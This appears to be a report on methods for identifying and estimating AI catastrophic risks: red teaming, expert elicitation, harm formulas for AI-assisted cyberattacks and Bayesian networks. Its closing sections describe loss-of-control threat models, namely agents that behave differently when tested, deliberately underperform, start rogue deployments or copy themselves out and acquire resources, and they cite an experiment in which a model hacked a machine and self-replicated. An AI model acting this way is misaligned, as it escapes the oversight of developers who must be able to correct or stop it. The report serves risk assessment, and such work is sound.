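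The output is a broad set of hazards, with a record of where each came from. Its weakness is a lack of depth, which Wisakanto and colleagues accept, saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The number of combinations also grows too quickly to check them all. A patient team could look through the 1,225 pairs that fifty items make, but not the 19,600 groups of three. For these larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues advise working from known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination. The individual hazards in their list are illustrations, and treating them as the complete list would be a misuse.

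### Panels, exercises and red teams

In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. A facilitator shares a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity stops the most senior person from deciding the result. To find routes to catastrophe, the facilitator would ask each expert how a model could contribute to a given catastrophe, and the panel would produce a ranked list of routes with the disagreements noted.

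Touzet and colleagues recommend Delphi for estimating probabilities, which is a different task from finding routes. Convergence among experts may improve an estimate, but it can make a search for routes worse, because the most valuable route may be one that a single microbiologist thought of and everyone else ranked last. A facilitator who uses Delphi to find routes should keep every suggestion from the first round, however it is later ranked. Discussion will not produce a route that depends on a field missing from the panel.

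In a tabletop exercise, people play their own jobs in a scenario while an organiser introduces new events. The Frontier Model Forum lists these exercises among the tools for simulating how risks might unfold. If librarians acted out the loss of a key, they might discover that the deputy who was supposed to hold a spare had left last year. Since someone has to write the scenario in advance, exercises mostly reveal missing steps and weak defences on a route that has already been identified. Each run also follows only one course of events, which depends heavily on who is playing.

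Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. Usually, testers get a list of things the model must not do and try to make it do them. In open-ended red teaming, skilled testers get the model and plenty of time but no list, and are asked to report anything that could contribute to serious harm. This is the most direct way to find an ability that nobody knew the model had.

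Open-ended testing can also give false reassurance. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, so a failed attempt to elicit an ability does not show that the model lacks it. More capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently. If three weeks of open-ended testing find nothing, the report should therefore state the testers' fields, the hours they worked and the tools they had.

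In the review of twelve safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would score only 47%.

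There is little evidence about which method finds the most routes. Touzet and colleagues compare the techniques by describing what each is for. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) found no earlier controlled experiments comparing fault trees, STPA and a third technique that examines a system component by component. The paper dealt with ordinary software and came four decades after the Reactor Safety Study made fault trees famous.

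Without such evidence, choosing methods that fail in different ways seems sensible. A team could start with a structured list for breadth, draw fault trees for the worst outcomes, apply STPA to its own controls, and give the model to testers for open-ended testing without showing them any of the results.

### Cutting the list down

These methods can produce hundreds of routes, and no company can build tests and safeguards for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

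- **Marginal risk.** The model adds danger beyond existing tools.
- **Severity.** The harm could be very large, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable route to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Speed or irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once it has begun.

Credibility is the hardest of these to apply because there are few past cases to go by. The Forum says developers must allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming "overly speculative", which leaves much to judgement.

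Requiring that a harm be fast or irreversible can also exclude important risks. A slow harm still qualifies if nobody can reverse it, but gradual harms often look reversible until it is too late to reverse them. Chin includes both gradual and sudden loss of control among six catastrophic risks. A team that considers only the next few months could easily exclude the gradual kind.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. All but "measurable" correspond roughly to the Forum's features. In April 2025 OpenAI placed three areas in its Tracked Categories, which have mature evaluations and safeguards: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It placed five others in its Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately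 underperforming), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

### When there is no test

There is a reasonable case for requiring a risk to be measurable. OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to levels of capability, and a company that cannot measure a capability cannot tell when a model has reached a given level. A rule that nobody can apply may be worse than no rule, because it gives the false impression that someone is monitoring the risk.

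But whether a risk is measurable depends on what tests people have built so far, not on how dangerous it is. Tests are likely to be missing for the newest and least understood abilities, so this criterion tends to remove the routes a team knows least about. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar problem in risk estimation, where analysts put numbers on whatever they have data for instead of what matters most in the causal chain.

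The Research Categories are a partial answer because they keep a risk in view while OpenAI develops threat models and evaluations for it, which is much better than dropping it. However, the safeguards OpenAI requires before deployment apply to capabilities it tracks, and a research category could stay untracked for years if the research is difficult or nobody funds it.

It would be better to decide whether to keep a route on the list separately from what to do about it. A plausible, severe route should stay on the list even if no one can test for it. If no test exists, the entry should include the person responsible for building one, the due date, and what the company will do if it releases a more capable model before the test is ready.

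### The removal of persuasion

When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023, persuasion was one of the team's subjects. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI said it had revised its categories to apply the five criteria and reflect its current understanding, but it did not say which criterion persuasion failed.

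"Measurable" would have been a weak reason even then. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes several experiments on AI persuasion. In one from 2024, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. A 2025 experiment found only small effects from tailoring. The results conflict, but researchers could clearly measure some persuasive effects.

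By June 2026 researchers could measure AI persuasion well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

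The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When it had to roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

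These results show that persuasion is measurable, but not that it is a route to catastrophe. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to take part, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than most strangers give a political message. On this evidence, OpenAI could reasonably argue that persuasion by itself fails the criterion "instantaneous or irremediable".

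That argument is weaker when persuasion is one step in a longer route. The bank thief needs the customer to believe a lie only until the money has moved. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could influence its auditors, who might need to be misled only until they approve it. The experiments tested neither situation, and giving away part of a small bonus is very different from handing over a password. But a threat modeller would still want to know how much a new model improves an attacker's chances at the persuasion step, and restrictions on political campaigning do not provide that information.

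Removing persuasion as a category is therefore defensible, provided that persuasion remains a step in the threat models for cyberattacks and loss of control, with its own tests. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, according to Chin. OpenAI could not have known the 2026 results when it made its decision, but they are a good reason to reconsider it.

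### How much of the list is missing

Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, which limits what a team can conclude from the routes it has found.

Suppose a team lists three independent routes and gives each a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the team missed seven more like these, the true figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Adding a route cannot lower the total, so an estimate from a partial list is a lower bound on the risk, provided the estimates for the listed routes are not too high.

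Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods produce lower bounds of this kind. These estimates are still useful for comparing safeguards or finding the most important known routes. They are much less suitable for showing that a model is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound. A safeguard can also look more effective than it is, because an attacker blocked on a listed route may switch to an unlisted one.

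Jackson and colleagues know of no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where specialists have detailed catalogues of attack methods, and it is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical cases to compare. A reviewer can still learn a lot from a few questions:

- Which routes did the team reject, who rejected them, and on which criterion? If the team kept no record, the reviewer cannot tell a considered decision from an oversight.
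- Did anyone remove a route only because there was no test for it?
- When did the list last gain a route, and where did it come from? A list that has not changed through several new models probably means that nobody is looking.
- Did people from outside the listed fields get time with the model, and did they see the list first?
- Which kinds of risk have no entries at all?

Chin's seven dimensions help with the last of these. They include whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from a model's competence or its failures, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it involves one AI agent or several. Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as a harm that humans cause intentionally, by a direct path, using a single capable AI agent. A team whose routes all fit that description has not looked at accidents or at harm that arises when many AI agents interact. Some gaps may be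 justified, but the team should be able to explain them.

A company with two teams can estimate how many routes both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The first team has found two thirds of the second team's routes. If it has found the same proportion of all routes, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious routes and overlook the same obscure ones.

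## Breaking a route into steps and estimating it

To decide which routes deserve the most work, a team needs a rough idea of how likely each one is and how much an AI model changes it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. The team chooses scenarios, breaks each one into a chain, and estimates the harm that attackers would do without AI. It then picks key risk indicators, which are measurements, such as benchmark scores, that serve as evidence for the numbers in the chain. Experts estimate how those numbers change as the scores rise, and a computer combines their estimates.

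Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They expect it to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Choosing scenarios and building the chain

A cyberattack scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Even with short lists of each, Murray and colleagues get 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence contractor, and favour attacks that have been common and that AI might make easier, more frequent or newly possible.

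They admit that this favours familiar attacks, and argue that novel ones will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for estimating next year's losses from cybercrime, but weaker for a team worried about catastrophe, because the first AI catastrophe may well be unlike anything before it.

The team then has to decide how finely to divide the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But if the steps are too small, two experts may picture different ways of completing them, and multiplying their answers can produce an estimate for an attack that nobody would carry out. A detailed chain of steps also leaves out detours that an expert would allow for when judging the attack as a whole.

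Murray and colleagues keep dividing the route until a specialist can estimate each step. They leave out anything that would help the attacker but isn't necessary, and they try not to count the same obstacle twice. In the bank theft example, the spam filter should not have its own step if the chance that a customer reads the email already accounts for it.

### The harm formula

For a crime that many people attempt, the chain gives this formula:

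expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × product of the steps' success rates × harm per success

Here is an invented example. Suppose 200 criminal groups each try to extort money from five companies a year. They have to get into the company's network (which works 50% of the time), avoid notice (40%), take control of important systems (30%) and make the company pay (50%). Each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is

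200 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) × $2 million = $60 million a year.

In other words, the groups make 1,000 attempts and 30 succeed. If an AI model raises the third step from 0.3 to 0.6, 60 attempts succeed and the harm doubles to $120 million. If AI also saves each group enough time to make ten attempts instead of five, the harm doubles again, to $240 million. Each change doubles the harm, but companies can respond to the first by protecting their important systems better, while the second calls for slowing the attackers down.

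The formula also limits how much AI can add at any one step, because no success rate can go above 1. AI can multiply the harm by at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, by improving the third step, and by at most 2 by improving the first. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues don't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since perfecting such a step would add at most 18% to the harm. The formula sets no such limit on the number of groups or the number of attempts.

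All this depends on the baseline figures for attackers without useful AI. Murray and colleagues take these from past cases and incident statistics, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test the review, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the stated reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that the review catches crude errors, but it involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

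### From a test score to a probability

The next task is to connect the chain to something evaluators can measure in an AI model. Murray and colleagues considered several kinds of key risk indicator. Uplift studies (which compare how people perform a task with and without AI) and red teaming give the fullest evidence, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. Reports of real incidents involving AI are still too scarce. That leaves benchmarks, which are cheap and can be run on every new model.

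Today's best models must score well below a benchmark's maximum, or its scores won't distinguish between better models. Researchers must also respect the benchmark, and its tasks must resemble the step being estimated. The team must be able to rank those tasks by difficulty, because the experts' estimates depend on the ranking. The experts suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten, and then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete the step.

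The experts answer this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the team draws a curve through the answers. When a new AI model comes out, the team can find its score on the curve without consulting the experts again. The method is therefore quick enough to keep up with new releases, but any mistake in the curve affects the estimate for every later model.

Murray and colleagues collect the answers with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method. The experts answer twice. Between rounds, they discuss their answers directly instead of only reading a facilitator's summary, to clear up misunderstandings rather than to reach agreement. The team then combines the second answers mathematically. For every number, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies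 between the two extremes.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had already tried this in a pilot that March. They took one step from a larger scenario, in which a criminal group develops malware and gets it working inside a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, each with the fastest human team's solving time. The pilot used five of these, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

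Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven who had misunderstood the question, leaving five. For an AI model that could solve only the easiest puzzle, the five experts' final estimates ranged from 25.5% to 28%. For a model that could solve the hardest one, their estimates were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%.

The gap in the middle matches the split between the experts' two discussion groups. The first group thought that an AI model able to solve such hard puzzles would help criminals a great deal, because many of them have limited skills. The second group thought that puzzles are tidier than real operations, so solving them shows little about whether a model would be useful in a real attack. One expert in that group said the discussion had made them think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled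 a real network. The five answers are therefore probably closer to two independent opinions than to five.

A team that used 75% instead of 38% in the harm formula would get an answer about twice as high. The average of the five estimates is 58%, which is far from what anyone in either group believed.

The pilot had other weaknesses. The experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. But more time might not have closed the gap, because the experts disagreed about what the puzzles measure, not about how well AI would do on them. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and that the field needs tests closer to real attacks.

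### Combining the estimates

The simplest way to combine the experts' answers would be to multiply their best guesses. This can go badly wrong, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and the average may be much higher. Suppose an expert thinks the harm from one successful extortion is most likely $2 million, but could be as little as $1 million or as much as $15 million. Murray and colleagues fit a curve called a PERT distribution to estimates like these, and its average is

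(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6 = (1 + 8 + 15) ÷ 6 = $4 million.

Using this average in the invented example raises the expected harm from $60 million to $120 million, even though nobody's estimates have changed.

For probabilities, the method uses a Beta distribution, a curve that covers only values from 0 to 1 and can lean towards either end. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each number in the formula from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. Using a single expert in each round keeps the values consistent, since someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step may expect the same of the others.

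The simulation gives a range of results, so the team can say how likely it is that the expected harm exceeds some amount. The range reflects how unsure the experts are about average yearly losses, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

Average harm is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Thirty extortions at $2 million each would not meet California's threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But suppose one success in 1,000 escalates and causes $1 billion in damage. With 30 successes a year, this raises expected annual harm by only about $30 million, but it creates a 3% chance of a catastrophe each year.

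Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates total harm when rare disasters cause much of it, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately. For a team trying to anticipate catastrophe, that separate model matters most, though an insurer covering ordinary cybercrime might manage without one for a while.

### When steps succeed or fail together

Multiplying the steps' success rates is reliable only if each rate is the chance of completing that step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*. Using each step's overall average instead can produce a large error.

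Take an attack with four steps, each of which succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Now suppose that half of all targets are badly defended, so every step works 90% of the time against them, and the other half are well defended, so every step works only 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

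0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33,

which is more than five times higher.

Experts can avoid the error by estimating each step only for attackers who have completed the earlier ones. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably facing a weak target, so the chance of completing the second is 0.82, not 0.5. The chances for the third and fourth steps are about 0.89 and 0.90, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives the right answer of 0.33. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates like these, but a tired expert may forget the condition, or someone may fill a gap with a statistic that averages over all targets. Anyone reviewing a threat model should check which attackers and targets each success rate describes.

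Other links are missing from the formula. If AI makes a crime easier, more people will probably attempt it, but Murray and colleagues don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success. They also assume the evaluations are accurate. If evaluators fail to draw out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, the estimates for many steps in many scenarios will be too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty would outweigh every other number in their models if they included it.

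### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the largest trial of the method so far. It covers nine kinds of attack, by attackers ranked from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable states). Its steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics.

Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen benchmarks and used only two, Cybench and BountyBench, for their first results. They rejected the others, often because these consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to mark the answers. BountyBench is built from 40 real software flaws. The researchers then estimated the yearly harm in three situations: attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI available in October 2025, and attackers with an AI model that could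 solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Attack | Attacker's level | Estimated harm with the AI of October 2025, compared with no useful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Higher, with many more attacks but no better success rate |
| Stealing and selling logins | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a company's online services | 3 | Higher |
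| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher, with more attackers taking part |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower, partly because of smaller estimated ransoms |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher, but with little AI help on the most sophisticated work |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower, with a fall in every part of the formula |

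An AI model that could solve every task raised the estimates further. AI showed no clear tendency to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single part of the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

There is some reason to doubt the two decreases, because a spy agency can stop using a tool it finds unhelpful, so access to AI should rarely leave it much worse off. The explanation given with the estimates was that AI tools would mislead or hinder attackers. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, and cutting off the upper end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same.

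The phishing result has a different problem. It is the largest increase of the nine, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, which is the main step in that scenario. The result may still be right, because AI models clearly can write persuasive personal emails. But we know that from general knowledge about AI, and a higher score on Cybench would not be good evidence that phishing had become more dangerous.

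Two assumptions raise the estimates: attackers have full use of the AI model, as if it had no safeguards, and defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues defend the first by arguing that determined attackers can currently get round most safeguards, and the second by arguing that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders do. A developer that wanted to know how much its safeguards reduce the risk would have to add the chance of getting past them as another step.

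The baseline figures are also unreliable. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often don't disclose attacks, so there is little data on how often each step succeeds. Much of the available data comes from firms that sell security products. The figures mostly predate widespread use of AI by attackers, as a baseline should, but they become outdated as cybercrime changes.

### Simulated experts

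Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this study, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, give a range and a reason for each, and then do a second round. Murray and colleagues say one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

For the other eight scenarios, they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies, and had it make estimates as each one. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

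The human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 0.3³ = 0.027 times the correct value, or about 1/37 of it. In the final results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'.

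The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because all five were the same AI model. Their uncertainty did not grow consistently for more capable AI, whereas the human experts became much less sure about abilities that nobody had yet seen.

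The human estimates were an imperfect standard too. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every task. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they probably should if they take their colleagues seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

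The choice between human and simulated experts can change an estimate tenfold, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts. The comparison doesn't show that the humans were right, however. The team could sensibly use simulated experts to produce quick first drafts for many scenarios, then decide which ones most need human experts' limited time.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to account directly for steps that succeed or fail together. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain factor and an arrow from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states in the nodes that point to it.

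The example of weak and strong targets can be drawn as a small network, with one node for the quality of the target's defences and an arrow from it to each of the four steps. Each step's table has two rows, 0.9 for a weak target and 0.1 for a strong one. The network then gives the correct answer of 0.33 without anyone having to work out the conditional probabilities in their head.

New evidence about one part of a network can also be used to update the rest. If defenders see an attacker complete the first step, the probability that the target is weak rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that the second step succeeds rises from 50% to 82%. The same calculation works backward from an outcome to its likely causes. Jackson and colleagues suggest starting from a breach of an intolerable level of risk and asking which combinations of conditions would most probably have led to it. They also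 suggest changing one node at a time to see which affects the risk most, and this could help a team choose its indicators.

One way to combine different kinds of evidence in the same network is to treat an expert's opinion as a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of a step at 30%, and the team gives this opinion the weight of ten cases, three of them successes. If investigators then find ten real cases with six successes, the combined estimate is nine out of 20, or 45%. As more real cases come in, the expert's opinion affects the estimate less.

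The six-step method of Murray and colleagues also uses a Bayesian network, but a very simple one in which each step depends only on the step before it and on a benchmark score. They can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, how the failure of one step changes the chance of another. Jackson and colleagues object that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs a lot of historical data. That isn't a strong objection to the six-step method, which runs its simulations on experts' estimates. The main choice is how many of the connections between steps to include.

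Each extra connection to a node multiplies the number of rows in its table. A node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 2³ = 8 rows. With ten, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and if each of the ten has three possible states, it needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The experts in the ransomware study took weeks to make about 50 estimates. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks scale poorly, both in the computing they need and in the number of values people must supply.

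A team can keep the tables small by bringing in a shared cause, as with the target's defences above, instead of linking every step to every other. It can also assume that each cause works separately, so that ten causes need only ten numbers. For example, if an attacker has two separate ways into a building, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, and nobody has to estimate the combination. But this assumption ignores interactions between causes, and those interactions may be why the team wanted a network.

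Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to build small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions in the near term. They point out that analysts already use such networks to study accidents with few recorded cases, such as ship collisions and chain reactions in industrial plants. They also warn that someone has to keep reviewing the network's structure as well as its numbers. If the network has no arrow from AI to a step, the estimate for that step will continue to leave out AI's effect, however much new evidence the team adds elsewhere.

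For most teams, it seems best to start with the simple chain and add a shared cause where the experts can name one that affects several steps, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the target's defences.

### False precision

A common objection to this kind of estimation is that it makes guesses look like measurements. "$60 million a year" sounds like an accountant's figure, and a manager may trust it more than "moderate risk" even if both come from the same conversation among five people.

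Jackson and colleagues share this worry about single figures, and argue that giving a full range prevents overconfidence. A range helps, but it covers only the doubts experts expressed about the numbers they were asked for. It does not account for missing steps, hidden connections between steps, or benchmarks that measure the wrong thing. In the ransomware study, the human and simulated experts each produced a range, and the choice between the two ranges mattered more than many of the uncertainties within either one.

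On the other hand, a rating of "moderate" rests on the same guesses and makes them harder to find. Because the experts in the pilot had to give numbers, their answers revealed that they disagreed specifically about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. If they had been asked for words, all five might have written "significant uplift" and thought they agreed. A numerical prediction can also be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some crime tenfold and the damage hardly changes, its builders know they need to re-examine it.

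How much precision a team needs depends on what the numbers are for. Suppose that, in the extortion example, one safeguard would halve the success rate of the third step and another would cut the number of attempts by 20%. The team is very unsure about the harm per success, so the true total could be $6 million or $600 million instead of $60 million. Whatever the total, the first safeguard removes half of the harm and the second removes a fifth, so the team can rank them with some confidence. But the team can't say whether the risk exceeds a regulator's limit of $100 million a year. Murray and colleagues likewise consider their own results useful for setting priorities, but not for basing decisions directly on the exact figures.

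Ranking still requires some accuracy, because errors don't always affect every safeguard equally. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the humans' on success rates but much lower on quantities. A team that relied on those estimates would tend to undervalue safeguards that reduce the number of attackers or attempts, compared with safeguards that make a step harder. This bias could partly explain the finding that attempts per attacker were never the main cause of the increase. Before acting on a ranking, a team should vary the doubtful numbers within their plausible ranges and see whether the order changes.

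A rough estimate can also be enough to apply a limit when it is far from that limit. With a limit of $10 billion, the extortion scenario on its own is well below it, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. A limit on the total risk from an AI model is much harder to apply, because the team has to add up every route, including those it has not modelled. Murray and colleagues do not give such a total. They found that experts could credibly estimate a scenario only if it was narrow and detailed, so they had to give up broad coverage.

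## Modelling harm that starts with the AI system itself

The harm formula for cyberattacks begins with the number of attackers and how often each one attempts an attack, both of which a threat modeller can estimate from past crimes. Loss of control has no attacker to profile, and nobody has a record of how often AI systems attempt something catastrophic.

Criminals also make their decisions separately, while copies of one AI model probably share the same faults. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model as agents, and its threat modellers estimate a 1% chance of some dangerous behaviour. If each agent has an independent 1% chance, about 100 will misbehave and the company will almost certainly notice. If the behaviour comes from a flaw in training, there is a 99% chance that no agent has it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. Both cases average 100 misbehaving agents, but the second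 is far more dangerous, and the company may see nothing wrong beforehand.

Testing can't easily make up for the missing statistics. If an agent behaves well in 10,000 tests, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) puts its failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Over ten million real tasks, that still allows up to 3,000 failures. The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they aren't if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

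### Could it, would it, and would its surroundings allow it?

A threat model for loss of control has to establish whether the system could cause the harm, whether it would, and whether its surroundings would allow it. A library, for example, might worry that its AI assistant will wipe the catalogue. The assistant could do it if it can work out the right commands. It would do it if training had left it with a goal that wiping the catalogue would serve, or if it badly misread a request to tidy up. Its surroundings would allow it if the assistant had permission to delete records and nobody could restore them.

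The harm can happen only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so one convincing no rules it out. But a team can't simply multiply the three probabilities, because the answers are connected, as the steps of a cyberattack are. A more capable model is also more likely to find a gap in its safeguards and is harder to judge from its behaviour in tests.

METR asks the same three questions, which it calls means, motive and opportunity. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes out as it works. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI.

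METR looked at whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. The main reassurance in early 2026 was therefore the agents' limited capabilities, and METR expected that reassurance to weaken substantially within months.

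The companies' terms limit how much the exercise can prove. Any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, and could redact or anonymise its own unpublished information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and the final report did not need the companies' approval.

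### Rogue replication

A rogue deployment would be harder to stop if the model got out of the company's computers. In November 2024 METR published a threat model for AI agents that spread this way, which it called rogue replication. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites it in briefly describing how an AI agent could copy its software onto the internet, acquire resources, and keep improving itself. The agent might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. The delay offers limited reassurance, because the developer can't retrain or switch off a copy that it can't find.

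Each step is also a possible barrier. For example, a frontier model may be too large to run on a single server, so a copy would need several expensive machines and a way to pay for them. People disagree about how easily anyone could cut off its access to those machines, since ordinary businesses rent the same ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure whether a model could replicate itself. It tests the model's ability to obtain resources, get a copy of itself out, set that copy up on new machines, and keep it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

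High scores on RepliBench need careful reading. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, but that score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time on each attempt would reach it, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%. If a route has four independent steps and the model gets one attempt at each, a 7% success rate gives

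0.07⁴ ≈ 0.000024,

or about one chance in 42,000. Retries improve those odds, but outside a test each failure may also alert somebody.

RepliBench scores its tasks separately, so for a while nobody knew whether a model could combine them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes the first experiment in which a model broke into a machine and set up a working copy of itself there. Threat models should therefore no longer treat the difficulty of linking the steps as a strong barrier in itself. It is less clear how long a copy would survive once people were looking for it. The experiment also tested only whether a model can copy itself when researchers ask it to, and a model that can may never do so unasked.

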